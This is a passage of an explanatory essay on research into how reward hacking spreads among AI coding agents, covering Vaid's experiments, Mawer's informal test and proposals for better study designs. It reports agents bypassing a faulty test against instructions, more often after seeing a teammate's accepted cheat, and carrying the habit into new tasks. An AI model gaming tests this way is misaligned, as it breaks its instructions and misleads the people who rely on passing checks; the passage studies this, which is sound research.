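In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads within groups of AI agents, using 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents wrote programs for tasks in which one automatic test was faulty. They were told not to bypass this test and could report the problem instead.

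Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) reports that agents cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate cheat and have the work accepted, but only 4% of the time after seeing only honest work. Marking the teammate's cheating as rejected did little to reduce cheating. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The habit also carried over to new tasks. Vaid gave agents a new problem and no record of their teammates' work. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. This resembles emergent misalignment, but it required only a few examples of other agents' work and no change to the model's parameters.

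One explanation is that the examples bring out a less honest character. Another is that the agents infer what their supervisors will accept, which would be reasonable induction, but care too little about the instructions. In a real company, an accepted shortcut is often a sign that nobody minds. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

Models differed here too. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 pointed out the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's programming agent on it 200 times. The agent never copied the cheat, but never removed it either. This was an informal test of one agent, so it doesn't refute Vaid's results, but it suggests that they depend on the model and the setting.

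Neither set of results shows whether values lack a core, because developers train their models differently. One company may have trained heavily against cheating, while another may have rewarded models for passing tests without checking how they passed. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Even if good conduct had a core that training could find, models would differ depending on whether their developers had tried to find it. A developer could also get a low rate without any such core, by training against each common form of cheating separately.

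A better test would hold those choices fixed. Researchers could start with several copies of one model, train some not to cheat in a single field, and teach the others a new skill in that field with the same amount of data. They could then measure how far the honesty and the skill each carried over to unrelated fields. The health experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues comes closest, because it changed only 5% of the training and tested conduct elsewhere. But it didn't measure how far a comparable skill carried over, so it cannot show whether conduct or skill generalizes further.
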